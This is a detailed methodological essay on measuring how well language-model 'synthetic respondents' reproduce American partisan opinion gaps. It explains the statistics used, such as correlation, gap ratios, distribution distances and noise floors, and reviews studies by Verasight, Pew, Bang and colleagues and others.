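The way a researcher codes the questions can also produce a high correlation. Suppose another model's gaps on the four issues are 40, 30, 45 and 50, nearly the reverse of the human pattern, so that r is −0.94. The researcher then switches to counting the share who want less immigration and the share who say the country spends too much on welfare. Republicans choose these answers more often, so both gaps become negative, at −40 and −30 for people and −45 and −50 for the model. The correlation rises to 0.98, though no opinion has changed, because it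 now mostly reflects that the model gets the direction of each gap right. Coding every question so that the human gap is positive avoids this problem.

Wang found a similar effect from pooling questions with different answer scales. The correlation was 0.82 across all countries and questions, but the median correlation for individual questions was only 0.44.

Fitting a straight line to the gaps recovers the information that the correlation leaves out:

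S = a + bH

The slope b is how much the synthetic gap grows for each extra point of human gap, and the intercept a is the synthetic gap the line predicts where real Democrats and Republicans agree. A perfect model would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Model A has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 25, while Model B has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.

The intercept is the less reliable number here because the smallest human gap is 30 points, and anything below that is extrapolation. Testing whether a model produces party differences that don't exist requires some questions that real members of both parties answer similarly. Sampling error in the human gaps lowers the slope. If each human gap in the example had a standard error of 2.8 points, a model that reproduced the true gaps exactly would have an expected slope of about 0.9 rather than 1.

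For a single score that includes these errors, researchers can use Lin's concordance coefficient:

2 × cov(H, S) / [var(H) + var(S) + (H̄ − S̄)²]

The coefficient equals 1 only when every synthetic gap matches the human one. Model A scores 0.15 and model B 0.11. Small errors lower the coefficient sharply when the human gaps are close together, as they are here. A model that added just 5 points to each human gap would score 0.81.

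### Gap ratio and gap error

The gap ratio, S / H, shows how much a model exaggerates or understates a difference. Model B's ratio is 0.5 on every issue. Model A's ranges from 1.5 on guns to 1.83 on welfare, because its 25-point excess is a larger proportion of a smaller human gap. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) uses this ratio with average scores on an answer scale instead of percentages.

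Ratios are hard to interpret when the human gap is small. If the human gap is 3 points and the synthetic gap is 9, the ratio is 3, but the 6-point difference could be mostly sampling error. Ratios also have a ceiling, because a gap between percentages cannot exceed 100 points. The ratio cannot go above 1.56 on Gallup's gun question, where the human gap is 64 points, but it could be nearly 10 on background checks, where the human gap is little more than 10 points. Averaging ratios can also hide errors. A model that halves one gap and increases another by half has an average ratio of 1.

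Mean absolute gap error measures the mistake in percentage points:

mean absolute gap error = Σ|S − H| / n

Model B has a lower average error than model A (20.6 points versus 25), but that ranking depends on the issues. Model B halves each human gap, so if all four gaps had been 60 points, its error would have been 30 points, while model A's would still have been 25. Comparing two models' average errors is fair only when both answered the same questions, and even then the ranking may not hold for questions with larger or smaller gaps.

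*MetaPersona* (2026), a study of predicted survey scores, gives formulas for two related measures. The average signed error, or bias, keeps the plus and minus signs. It is +25 for model A, which exaggerates the party gap, and −20.6 for model B, which understates it. Root mean squared error, or RMSE, squares the errors before averaging and then takes the square root, so large misses count for more. A model that is off by 10 points on each of four issues has the same mean absolute error as one that is right on three and off by 40 on the fourth, but their RMSEs are 10 and 20.

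### Errors within each party

As noted earlier, a model can get the gap right and the level of support wrong. Rearranging the formula for gap error shows why:

S − H = (D′ − R′) − (D − R) = (D′ − D) − (R′ − R)

The error in the gap is the error among Democrats minus the error among Republicans, so the gap hides any error that is the same in both parties. When the parties are equal in size and there are no independents, the topline error is the average of the two party errors, so the topline hides errors that offset each other in opposite directions.

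In this invented example, two synthetic samples answer a question that 80% of real Democrats and 40% of real Republicans support:

| Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Synthetic X | 90 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Synthetic Y | 95 | 25 | 70 | 60 |

Sample X has the right gap, although support is 10 points too high in both parties. Sample Y has the right topline, but support is 15 points too high among Democrats and 15 points too low among Republicans, so its gap is 30 points too wide. Someone who checked only the gap or only the topline would therefore accept one of these flawed samples.

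Reporting the gap error and the topline error together closes this loophole in the two-party case. The Democratic error is the topline error plus half the gap error, and the Republican error is the topline error minus half the gap error. For Y, these are +15 and −15. Real samples also contain independents, whose errors affect the topline but not the gap, so publishing the error for each group is simpler. Verasight did this for its synthetic polls and found larger errors within the parties than in the toplines.

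### Distance between whole answer distributions

Party errors usually concern one answer, or several answers combined. Pew's abortion question has four options, and combining them into "legal" and "illegal" can hide a good deal. Here are invented percentages for Republicans:

| Answer | Real Republicans | Synthetic Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 10 | 0 |
| Legal in most cases | 26 | 36 |
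| Illegal in most cases | 42 | 64 |
| Illegal in all cases | 22 | 0 |

Among both real and synthetic Republicans, 36% want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, so the party error is zero. But 32% of the real Republicans chose either "legal in all cases" or "illegal in all cases", and none of the synthetic ones did.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options one step apart, it is

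W = Σ|F(k) − G(k)|

where F(k) and G(k) are the human and synthetic shares choosing option k or any option before it. In the table, the human running totals are 10%, 36% and 78%, and the synthetic ones are 0%, 36% and 100%. The differences are 10, 0 and 22 points, so W is 0.32. This is equivalent to moving 32 of every 100 people by one step.

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares option by option instead:

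KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the human share for an option and q the synthetic share. If no synthetic respondent chooses an option that some people chose, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, as it would be in the abortion example. Researchers can avoid this by adding a tiny share to every option, but the result then depends on the size of that share. In the example, making the added share ten times smaller raises the divergence by about 0.74.

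The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1, and in the example it is 0.18. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) used it to test whether changes to the prompt made answers to ANES questions more realistic. The divergence does not show the direction of a difference, so they paired it with a signed measure of how far the model leaned toward socially approved answers. They counted a change as reducing that bias only if both measures fell.

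*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers Wasserstein distance for rating scales because it accounts for the order of the options. Changing "strongly agree" to "agree" adds less distance than changing it to "strongly disagree". The two divergences would stay the same if someone shuffled the options. But using Wasserstein distance requires assuming how far apart the options are, and "not sure" has no natural place in the order.

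The distance should be calculated separately for each party. If a researcher pooled sample Y's Democrats and Republicans, the distance from the human data would be zero, because overall support is 60% in both sample Y and the human data. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, calculated Wasserstein distances separately by party. Small distances in both parties also limit the error in the gap. If W is 0.05 in each party, the gap cannot be off by more than 10 percentage points, wherever the researcher divides the scale.

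Synthetic respondents can reproduce the party gap perfectly on every question without resembling real people. Bang and colleagues showed this with a control that used no language model and drew each answer at random from the distribution for that question within the respondent's party. This reproduces the party gaps apart from sampling error, but in one survey, opinions on unrelated issues were only about half as correlated as among real people. Asking the same simulated person twice also produced very inconsistent answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) therefore compares complete sets of answers to find real people with no close counterpart in the synthetic sample.

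### Standardized gaps and flattening

Studies that use rating scales often report a standardized gap, Cohen's d:

d = (average among Democrats − average among Republicans) / standard deviation within the parties

Dividing the party gap by the standard deviation allows comparison between questions with different scales. Suppose real Democrats average 5 on a seven-point scale and real Republicans average 4, with a standard deviation of 1.25 in each party. The gap is one point, so the standardized gap, d, is 0.8.

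Suppose a model gets both averages right but its answers within each party are half as spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.625. The gap is still one point, but d is 1.6. The model has made the members of each party too similar (flattening), but a researcher who looked only at d would conclude that it had doubled the difference between the parties. Flattening also affects other statistics that depend on the spread within parties. For example, with parties of equal size, party accounts for d² / (d² + 4) of the variation in answers, which here would rise from 14% to 39%.

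Kang and colleagues simulated how Democrats and Republicans rate the two parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. On one comparison, the human gap was 1.63 points and a method based on GPT-4o produced a gap of 1.26, which understated the difference. But the standardized gap (d) was larger for the simulated answers, at 3.63 compared with 2.21 for people, because the simulated answers had less than half the spread of the human ones.

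The reverse can also happen. If a model doubles both the gap and the spread, d stays at 0.8 and looks perfect.

It is safer to report the party gap in scale points and to report the spread separately, as the model's standard deviation divided by the human one. Wang decided in advance to accept ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. Researchers who need a standardized gap can divide both the synthetic and human gaps by the human standard deviation, so that the comparison reflects only differences between the averages.

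Yes-or-no questions work differently because the standard deviation depends entirely on the proportion p who say yes, as √[p(1 − p)]. A party in which 95% say yes has less spread than one in which 70% do. Flattening on these questions therefore moves the percentages toward 0 or 100. If the two parties move toward opposite ends, the raw gap also widens.

### The noise floor

A second human survey would not reproduce the reference survey exactly, so it makes little sense to expect a model to. The noise floor is the error that a second survey of the same size would show from sampling alone.

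Verasight estimated it by repeatedly drawing 1,000 respondents from its own survey data. It made 100 draws and measured how far each was from the full results on average. The same procedure works for party gaps:

1. Calculate the party gap in the full reference survey.
2. Draw a random sample of its respondents, with replacement, of the size to be imitated.
3. Calculate the gap in the draw and record how far it is from the full survey's gap.
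4. Repeat several hundred times and average the differences.

With 500 people per party and shares of 80% and 40%, the standard error of the gap is 2.8 points. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 2.3 points. If the survey uses weights, the draws should use them too, which will usually raise this error.

Bang and colleagues instead compared two separate groups of real respondents, scoring one as if it were the synthetic sample. Both groups contain sampling error, so the floor is higher, at about 3.2 points in the 80-and-40 example. The gap ratio between their human groups ranged from 0.98 to 1.09 across surveys. A synthetic gap ratio of 1.05 would therefore be weak evidence that a model exaggerates the party gap.

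Which floor applies depends on the size of the synthetic sample. A synthetic sample as small as the human one adds its own random error, so the floor is 3.2 points. With tens of thousands of personas, that error almost disappears, leaving only the reference survey's error and a floor of 2.3 points. The floor may be lower still if the personas copy the reference survey's own respondents, because the two samples then share some of their sampling error.

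An error of zero would mean the model had matched the survey's random sampling noise as well as respondents' opinions. This can happen by luck on one question. If a model's errors are far below the floor on many questions, a more likely explanation is that it was exposed to the survey's results or that the researcher adjusted it to fit them.

The floor also helps separate the model's error from the survey's. If the two are independent, their squares add up:

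observed RMSE² ≈ model error² + standard error²

A model with an observed RMSE of 5 points, tested against gaps with a standard error of 2.8 points, has an underlying error of about √(25 − 8), or 4.1 points.

Another way to express the result is as the number of people a human survey would need to be equally accurate. If 80% of one party and 40% of the other hold a view, a typical gap error of 10 points corresponds to a human survey with 40 people in each party. *Synthetic social data* (2025) made a similar comparison using the World Values Survey and found that the average of two real respondents was closer to the human result than the synthetic data in 61% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because interviewing more people makes a survey more accurate, whereas Verasight found that adding synthetic respondents barely helped.

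A noise floor is more important for distances between distributions than for gaps. Sampling error can make a gap too large or too small, so the errors tend to average out across issues, but it pushes a distance up when the true distance is zero, because a distance can't be negative. The problem is worst in small groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* notes that a group with 15 survey respondents gives a much less stable distribution than one with 350.

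A model's answers also vary randomly between runs. Wang ran identical prompts twice and found that the correlation for a typical question changed by 0.06. A researcher who changes a prompt and sees a smaller improvement can't be confident that the new prompt helped.

All of these floors leave out errors that more interviews would not fix, such as differences in wording or in who agrees to take part. These errors can be much larger than sampling error. Even the polling averages in Verasight's Senate comparison were typically off by several points.

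### Which measure to use

Matching the direction of the human gap is enough for a first check that the personas and the code work. Someone choosing issues for a human survey about party conflict can rely on rank order, since exaggerated gaps don't matter if the most divisive issues still rank highest.

Claims about how divided the parties are need additional measures. Mean absolute gap error, compared with the noise floor, shows the model's typical error, and the gap ratio for each issue shows whether the model exaggerates the gap. Correlation adds little to these measures and is misleading by itself, because models A and B correlate perfectly with real party gaps despite getting the size of those gaps wrong.

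A campaign that wants to know how many Republicans support a policy should look at the error among Republicans, not the party gap. If it also wants to know how many Republicans hold strong views, or who disagrees with the party line, it needs the distance between answer distributions and the ratio of standard deviations. Studies of how opinions fit together, such as whether the Republicans who want stricter gun laws also support legal abortion, need to compare respondents' full sets of answers.

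Whatever the use, researchers should choose the measure and the passing score before they see the results, as Wang did with the thresholds for correlation and spread. With so many measures, a weak model will usually do well on at least one.

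## What comparisons with American surveys have found

Synthetic respondents often come close to the overall results of real polls on questions that pollsters ask all the time, and do much worse on other questions. Researchers broadly agree on this, but their results conflict on the party gap. Several teams found synthetic Democrats and Republicans further apart than real ones, while in Verasight's most elaborate synthetic poll they were too close together.

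### An early test with feeling thermometers

ANES asks people to rate how warmly they feel toward groups such as labor unions or the police on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) put similar questions to ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, using personas built from the demographic and political traits of real respondents in the 2016 and 2020 surveys.

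The model's average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied too little. In a regression, the coefficient on party estimates how much warmer Democrats feel toward unions than Republicans of the same age, race and education. Regression coefficients in the synthetic data often differed significantly from those in ANES, so a researcher could get the average right and still draw the wrong conclusion about who holds an opinion.

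Bisbee and colleagues also found that the same prompt gave different results over three months. Companies can update the models they host, so a prompt may produce a synthetic sample that passes a check in spring and one that fails it in summer. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and the size of its errors is weak evidence about current models. But the narrow spread appears in later tests too.

### Gaps that are too wide

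Bang and colleagues measured party gaps using models from 2026. Each persona listed a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They tested two open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on one of the three. The table shows the gap ratios, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Survey | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
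| 2024 GSS: 856 people, 12 questions | 1.39 | 1.56 | not tested |
| Federal spending: 1,284 people, 5 areas | 1.55 | 1.76 | not tested |
| Climate, taxes and other policies: 622 people, 14 questions | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |

Every ratio is far above those the team found between two groups of real people, which were no higher than 1.09. The GSS result is the most relevant to national opinion, because the people in the policy survey and some of those in the spending survey came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It also shows the least exaggeration.

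If the GSS ratios applied to Pew's abortion question, where the human gap is 48 points, the synthetic gap would be 67 points with Qwen and 75 with Gemma. The ratios can't apply equally to every question, because a gap can't exceed 100 points, which limits the ratio on Gallup's question about gun sales to 1.56. The exaggeration is probably smaller on questions that already divide the parties sharply.

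The models also made members of each party too similar. The spread of answers within parties was 83% to 91% of the human spread for Qwen, 56% to 63% for Gemma, and 41% for GPT-6.1-Sol. GPT-6.1-Sol's standardized party gap would therefore be more than five times the human one (2.23 / 0.41).

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, used 52 attitude questions from the 2024 GSS to examine how opinions on different issues were correlated in 28 models. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among synthetic personas as among real people. For example, a persona's view on climate policy predicted its view on health care for veterans too well.

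GPT-6.1-Sol was the most advanced of the three models that Bang and colleagues tested, and it did worst on all of these statistics. This is evidence that better models will not solve the problem on their own. But the difference may be partly due to the procedure, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all 14 questions in a single reply, while the team read the open models' probabilities for each question separately.

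In Pew's test of digital twins, published in September 2026, Smith and colleagues also found exaggerated differences between demographic groups and some answers that were nearly universal. Their main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), concludes that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults.

Neither finding shows whether the party gap was too wide. Nearly unanimous answers within each party widen the gap when the parties take opposite sides, but shrink it when they take the same side. For instance, over 90% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans support universal background checks, so a model that put both at 99% would erase the gap. Large errors among Republicans can also widen or narrow the gap. If 40% of real Republicans support a policy that most Democrats favor, a synthetic share of 25% makes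 the gap too wide and one of 55% makes it too narrow.

### Verasight's polls

Verasight has published a series of tests since August 2025. The first, described at the start, used 1,500 respondents, and *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) gives its results. The personas included each respondent's party and ideology, and the prompt asked the model for the most likely answer. The table compares the answers from GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate model tested, with the respondents' real answers.

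| Question | Answer | Real (%) | Synthetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's performance | Approve | 42 | 39 |
| | Disapprove | 55 | 60 |
| | Don't know | 3 | 0 |
| Local zoning rules | Limit them to build more homes | 28 | 59 |
| | Keep them unchanged | 43 | 41 |
| | Don't know | 29 | 0 |

The model was off by a few points on Trump's approval, a well-known partisan question, but it reversed the result on zoning. The missing "don't know" answers explain only part of the zoning error. Among real people who gave an opinion, 39% wanted to limit zoning rules, still 20 points below the synthetic figure.

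Average errors ranged from 4 to 23 points across the OpenAI models that Morris tried. When he showed the model 50 real personas with their answers before asking about a new one, the average error rose from 4 points to 6.

Morris concluded that the model tended to polarize answers to questions on which opinion does not divide neatly along party lines. The model also made Black respondents too left-leaning. In the synthetic sample, 85% of them disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% in the real one. Most Black Americans vote Democratic, so the model may have assigned them the typical Democratic answer too often.

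In the next test, reported in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) used GPT-5 and tried to improve the personas by adding official records of whether each person had voted in 2024 and the person's own opinion of Trump's tariffs. The most accurate version on the congressional vote came within one point of the real result but was the least accurate on Trump's approval. The richest personas were off by 11.3 points on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status. A different one of the four versions was most accurate on each of the three questions, so accuracy on one partisan question was a poor guide to accuracy on another.

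For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which they put to 2,000 people and to a matching synthetic sample from GPT-5.2, whose personas included party, ideology and 2024 vote. Across 52 single-answer questions, the average error was 14.5 points. It was lowest on political questions, at 12.1 points, and highest on health care, at 23.4. Some partisan questions had far smaller errors, such as 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests.

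Questions that allowed several answers had such poor results that Morris and Leff left them out of these averages. Four options that more than 30% of people had selected never appeared in the synthetic data.

The synthetic toplines in this test were too similar to one another. For each 10-point increase in real support for an answer, synthetic support rose by only 8.2 points. This is compatible with party gaps that are too wide. If the parties were equal in size, and every synthetic Democrat chose one answer and every synthetic Republican another, every topline would be 50%.

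### THESEUS and the opposite error

In June 2026, Verasight reported on a more ambitious system called THESEUS, with which it tried to give synthetic polling its best chance. Earlier tests had copied the traits of people who had already taken the survey. THESEUS started from census data, which contain no political information, and worked as follows:

1. Verasight drew 1,000 adult citizens from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with their age, sex, race, education, income and location.
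2. It predicted each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source, using statistical models built on about 15,000 of its own interviews. Filling in missing traits this way is called imputation.
3. GPT-5.4 received each profile, reasoned step by step about the person, and stated a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions.
4. Verasight weighted the synthetic answers as it would weight a real poll, and compared them with the 15,000 interviews.

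The average topline error was 6.6 points. THESEUS was off by 1.8 points on the congressional vote and 2.1 on Trump's approval, close to the sampling error for a poll of 1,000 people. At the other extreme, it was off by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strike in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training.

The errors within parties were much larger, at 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. Verasight found that the system pulled both parties toward an even split, making Democrats look less left-leaning and Republicans less right-leaning than they were. The error in the gap between the two parties averaged 25.5 points if their errors ran in opposite directions on every answer, and less if they sometimes ran in the same direction.

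Most attempts to reduce the errors did little. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people lowered the topline error by only 0.1 points and left the party errors at around 11 points. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude or using a smaller version of GPT-5.4 made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most, lowering the overall error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Adding current news to the prompt made the errors worse on most questions, because the model moved every simulated person toward the national opinion described in the news.

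### Why some gaps are too wide and others too narrow

The tests differ in several ways at once.

| Test | Model | Source of party | How the model answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | Qwen, Gemma | Respondent | Draw from token probabilities | Party gap 1.4 to 1.8 times too wide |
| Bang and colleagues | GPT-6.1-Sol | Respondent | One chosen answer | Party gap 2.2 times too wide |
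| Morris | GPT-4o-mini | Respondent | One chosen answer | Answers too polarized |
| Verasight (THESEUS) | GPT-5.4 | Imputation | Stated probabilities | Parties too close together |

The imputed traits, the stated probabilities and the instructions about "don't know" could each have narrowed the party gaps in THESEUS. These explanations are inferences from the study designs, because no experiment here changed one of these features while holding the others fixed.

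Imputation can weaken the link between party and other political traits. Verasight used separate models to predict party, ideology and vote from demographics and location. Separate predictions produce too many Democrats who voted for Trump and too many Republicans who voted against him, unless demographics and location explain the whole connection between party and vote. Drawing each trait at random causes the same problem.

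Suppose, with invented figures, that a language model produces 90% support for a policy among Democrats who voted Democratic, 10% among Republicans who voted Republican, and 50% among people whose party and vote conflict. If party and vote match for 95% of people in each party, the gap between the parties is 76 points. If imputation lowers the match rate to 70%, the gap falls to 56 points, even though the model's answers for each type of persona haven't changed.

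Verasight checked its imputed traits and found that they missed the real distributions by about 3.6 points. It attributes the remaining 3.0 points of the 6.6-point topline error to the language model. But a sample can have the right number of Democrats and the right number of Trump voters while combining the two wrongly, and a check of toplines would not reveal this. The subtraction is also questionable, because if the two sources of error were independent, their squares would add up to the square of the total, and the language model's share would be closer to 5.5 points.

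Asking a model to state probabilities may also narrow the gap. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of putting 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study to GPT-4o-mini. They divided the public into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. In one version, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of a group. In the other, it stated in a single reply what percentage of the group would choose each option.

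The stated percentages were closer to the real distribution than the individual answers were in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons. The stated percentages were slightly too spread out, while the individual answers were far too uniform, with an error in spread ten times as large. On a yes-or-no question, too much spread means that the percentages are too close to 50%, which is the direction of the error in THESEUS. The individual answers were at a disadvantage, though, because all 20 came from the same brief description, and a sample of varied personas would normally produce more spread.

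This can't be the whole explanation. Bang and colleagues also drew answers from Qwen and Gemma according to the models' token probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely answer, and the gaps were still too wide. Allowing for uncertainty therefore does not remove the exaggeration by itself, though the percentages a model writes down may behave differently from its token probabilities.

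"Don't know" answers could have raised some results and lowered others. Suppose the gap between the parties would be 40 points if everyone had an opinion, but 29% of each party is undecided, as in the zoning question. The real gap is then about 28 points. A model that never answers "don't know" would produce a gap of 40 points and a ratio of 1.4, even if it perfectly predicted the answers of everyone who had an opinion.

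The THESEUS prompt was meant to correct this but may have overcorrected. It instructed the model to give "don't know" a probability of 18% to 35% on policy questions that people rarely think about, and it listed deportation among the topics that many Americans have never considered. If 10% of each party were really undecided and the model assigned 30% to "don't know", a 36-point gap between the parties would shrink to 28 points.

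In a later test on the 2026 Senate elections, Verasight extended the THESEUS approach to individual states and used a newer model, GPT-6, to estimate how 1,000 personas in each state would vote. The synthetic voters reproduced the direction of most demographic differences in the CNN Voter Poll, with a correlation of 0.79, but again understated their size. This suggests that something in the approach, not just GPT-5.4, causes this compression. The test doesn't show which feature is responsible, because Verasight again used statistically constructed personas and probabilities together.

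An experiment could separate two of the explanations by giving one model the same questions with reported party and with imputed party, and collecting both single answers and stated probabilities in each case. If imputation causes the compression, the party gap should be narrower with imputed party in both formats. Until someone runs such a test, the direction of the error in a new synthetic sample is hard to predict from the model's name alone.

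Methods that use reported party can also make the gap between parties too narrow, as the GPT-4o method in the study by Kang and colleagues did.

### Results by issue

The best evidence here on abortion and guns comes from the GSS comparison by Bang and colleagues. Its 12 questions covered five areas: abortion and sexual morality, crime and guns, redistribution, civil liberties, and confidence in institutions. The gap ratios of 1.39 and 1.56 are averages across all five areas, so they do not show whether the models did better on abortion than on guns.

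Verasight's THESEUS test has individual questions on immigration and social spending, but it reports their errors for all respondents together, not for each party. The published average errors can be misleading when compared across questions, because the questions have different numbers of answer options. If 10% of respondents moved from one option to another, the average error per option would be 10 points on a question with two options but only 4 points on one with five. The last column of the table shows the share of synthetic respondents who would have to change their answers to match the real results, which is the average error multiplied by the number of options and divided by two.

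| Question | Average error per option (points) | Options | Share who would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deport all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 | 3 | 14% |
| Make high-skill immigration easier | 4.1 | 5 | 10% |
| Raise taxes on corporations and high incomes to expand social services | 6.1 | 6 | 18% |
| Choose between tax cuts, the deficit and social spending | 11.0 | 4 | 22% |
| Adopt single-payer health care | 6.5 | 5 | 16% |
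| Trump's approval | 2.1 | 3 | 3% |
| Congressional vote | 1.8 | 3 | 3% |

The synthetic answers to the tax question look more accurate than those to the deportation question by average error, but they are less accurate by the share of respondents who would have to change their answers. The answers to all five policy questions are far less accurate than those to the two standard political questions.

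The immigration results also depend on the question. Verasight's earlier question offered only two options, deportation or a path to legal status, so its error of 11.3 points means that about 11% of the synthetic respondents would have to switch answers to match the real survey. The share was similar for the question on high-skill immigration, although the average error per option there was less than half as large.

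None of the THESEUS questions uses the word "welfare" or asks about assistance to the poor. The tax and budget questions combine social spending with taxes, corporations and Trump's proposals, which probably makes them more partisan than the GSS spending questions. Bang and colleagues' survey on federal spending is closer in form to the GSS questions. In that survey, the party gap was 1.55 times too wide with Qwen and 1.76 times with Gemma.

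### Interviews, backstories and survey training

Models have done better when given much more information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed over 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then answered GSS questions as each person. Its answers matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a fair standard because no model could be expected to predict random changes in people's answers. Accuracy also differed less between ideological groups when the model used interviews than when it used personas based on demographics.

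Morris and colleagues accept that the interviews improved GSS answers, but point out that the interviews brought no significant advantage over simpler personas on personality questions or economic games. The method also requires interviewing a real person for every simulated one, so it saves money only if researchers can reuse the transcripts for many later questions.

Having a lot of data about a person doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of their answers. Toubia (2025) tested digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers. This is hard to compare with Park's 85%, because the outcomes were different and correlation is a stricter measure than rate of agreement. If 90% of people choose the same answer, a model can agree with most of them without using any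 information about individuals.

Another approach is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on survey results. Suh and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,362 survey questions with answers from many population groups, and trained models to predict the distribution of each group's answers. This reduced the distance between predicted and real distributions by up to 46%, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups not in the training data. The result is among the more promising for studying party differences, because the models are trained directly on differences between groups.

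Verasight argues that fine-tuning a model for questions about new events defeats the purpose, because a researcher would have to run original surveys to get the training data. A fine-tuned model can also match each group's answers to individual questions without reproducing how a person's answers to different questions are related. Bang and colleagues cite work by Williams and colleagues in which fine-tuned models failed to reproduce the correlations between questions in the World Values Survey.

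Long backstories take less work to produce because the model writes them itself. Kang and colleagues had a model generate life stories in the form of long interviews and used them as personas. On questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, the distribution of answers was up to 87% closer to the human one than with earlier methods.

Backstories did less well when Bang and colleagues tested the consistency of simulated people. They tried several types of backstory, higher temperatures, and an instruction to give personas mixed views. These changes made opinions on different issues less tightly linked, which is more realistic, but mainly by making the answers more random. With Qwen, the adjusted personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. When the team forced the personas to answer consistently, the improvement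 disappeared.

Bang and colleagues therefore proposed giving each persona stable opinions of its own. For example, a persona might be somewhat more conservative on taxes than most people who share its politics, or might rarely follow politics. Less engaged personas depart from their party's position more often. With Qwen on the policy survey, correlations between unrelated issues fell from 1.73 to 1.10 times the human level, and the personas were 95% as consistent as real people.

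However, the main version of this method requires researchers to already know how Democrats, independents and Republicans answer each question, because its last step adjusts the synthetic answers to match those figures. The method can help researchers study which opinions people tend to hold together, but it cannot independently estimate how far apart the parties are.

### Commercial interests

Some of this evidence comes from companies with a stake in the outcome. Verasight's discouraging results support its own business, but the company published the THESEUS prompt and the wording of all 16 questions, which makes the test easier to repeat. It also reported where the method worked well.

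StatSocial sells synthetic samples, so it has an incentive to report small errors. Its *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* puts the average error of its digital twins at 3.3 points against published results from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, compared with 5 to 6 points for traditional online panels that people volunteer to join. Even if the 3.3-point figure is right, the errors within each party could be much larger, as they were in THESEUS.

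## Party stereotypes, memorised polls and prompt effects as causes

A synthetic sample can have the right party gap even if the model is poor at predicting what individual members of each party think. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of Republican women and 20% of Republican men support a gun policy, for 40% of Republicans overall. A model that answers "support" for a random 40% of its Republican personas gets the party's figure right. If it also gets the Democrats' figure right, the gap is right too. But the sample would show about the same support among Republican men and women, when the women are actually three times as likely to support the policy.

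A model can produce a plausible gap between the parties by relying on party stereotypes or by repeating polls from its training text. Later training may also push its personas toward socially approved answers. These errors can offset one another, so an accurate gap doesn't rule any of them out.

### How a stereotype exaggerates a real difference

People tend to give too much weight to traits that distinguish a group from others, even if few of its members have them. For example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with fewer than 2% of people worldwide, so red hair comes to mind easily and seems more common among the Irish than it is. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make the same mistake about American parties in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*.

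They measure how representative an answer a is of Republicans with a ratio:

P(a | Republican) / P(a | Democrat)

The ratio can be high for an answer that few Republicans give, as long as even fewer Democrats give it. On the ANES's seven-point question about defense spending, the most common Republican answer was the midpoint, 4, chosen by 28%. The most representative answer was 6, which was 2.36 times as common among Republicans as among Democrats. Someone relying on a stereotype would therefore place the typical Republican too close to 6.

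The test used ten ANES questions on subjects such as abortion, health insurance and defense. ANES asks people where they stand and where they would place each party. The team asked six models to place the parties, 20 times each, then compared both the models' and people's placements with the average positions of real Democrats and Republicans.

To measure exaggeration, the team assumed that a guess about Republicans starts from their true average and moves further away from the Democrats:

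guess = R̄ + γ(R̄ − D̄)

R̄ and D̄ are the true averages, and γ (gamma) is the overshoot as a share of the true gap. An accurate guess has a γ of 0. If Democrats average 3.5 and Republicans 4.5, the guess for Republicans is 4.94 when γ is 0.44 and 6.16 when γ is 1.66.

People's guesses had an average γ of 0.44. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 for the smallest Llama 3 model to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. All six models exaggerated more than people did, but the values varied widely between questions, so the difference between the smallest Llama 3 model and people could easily be due to chance.

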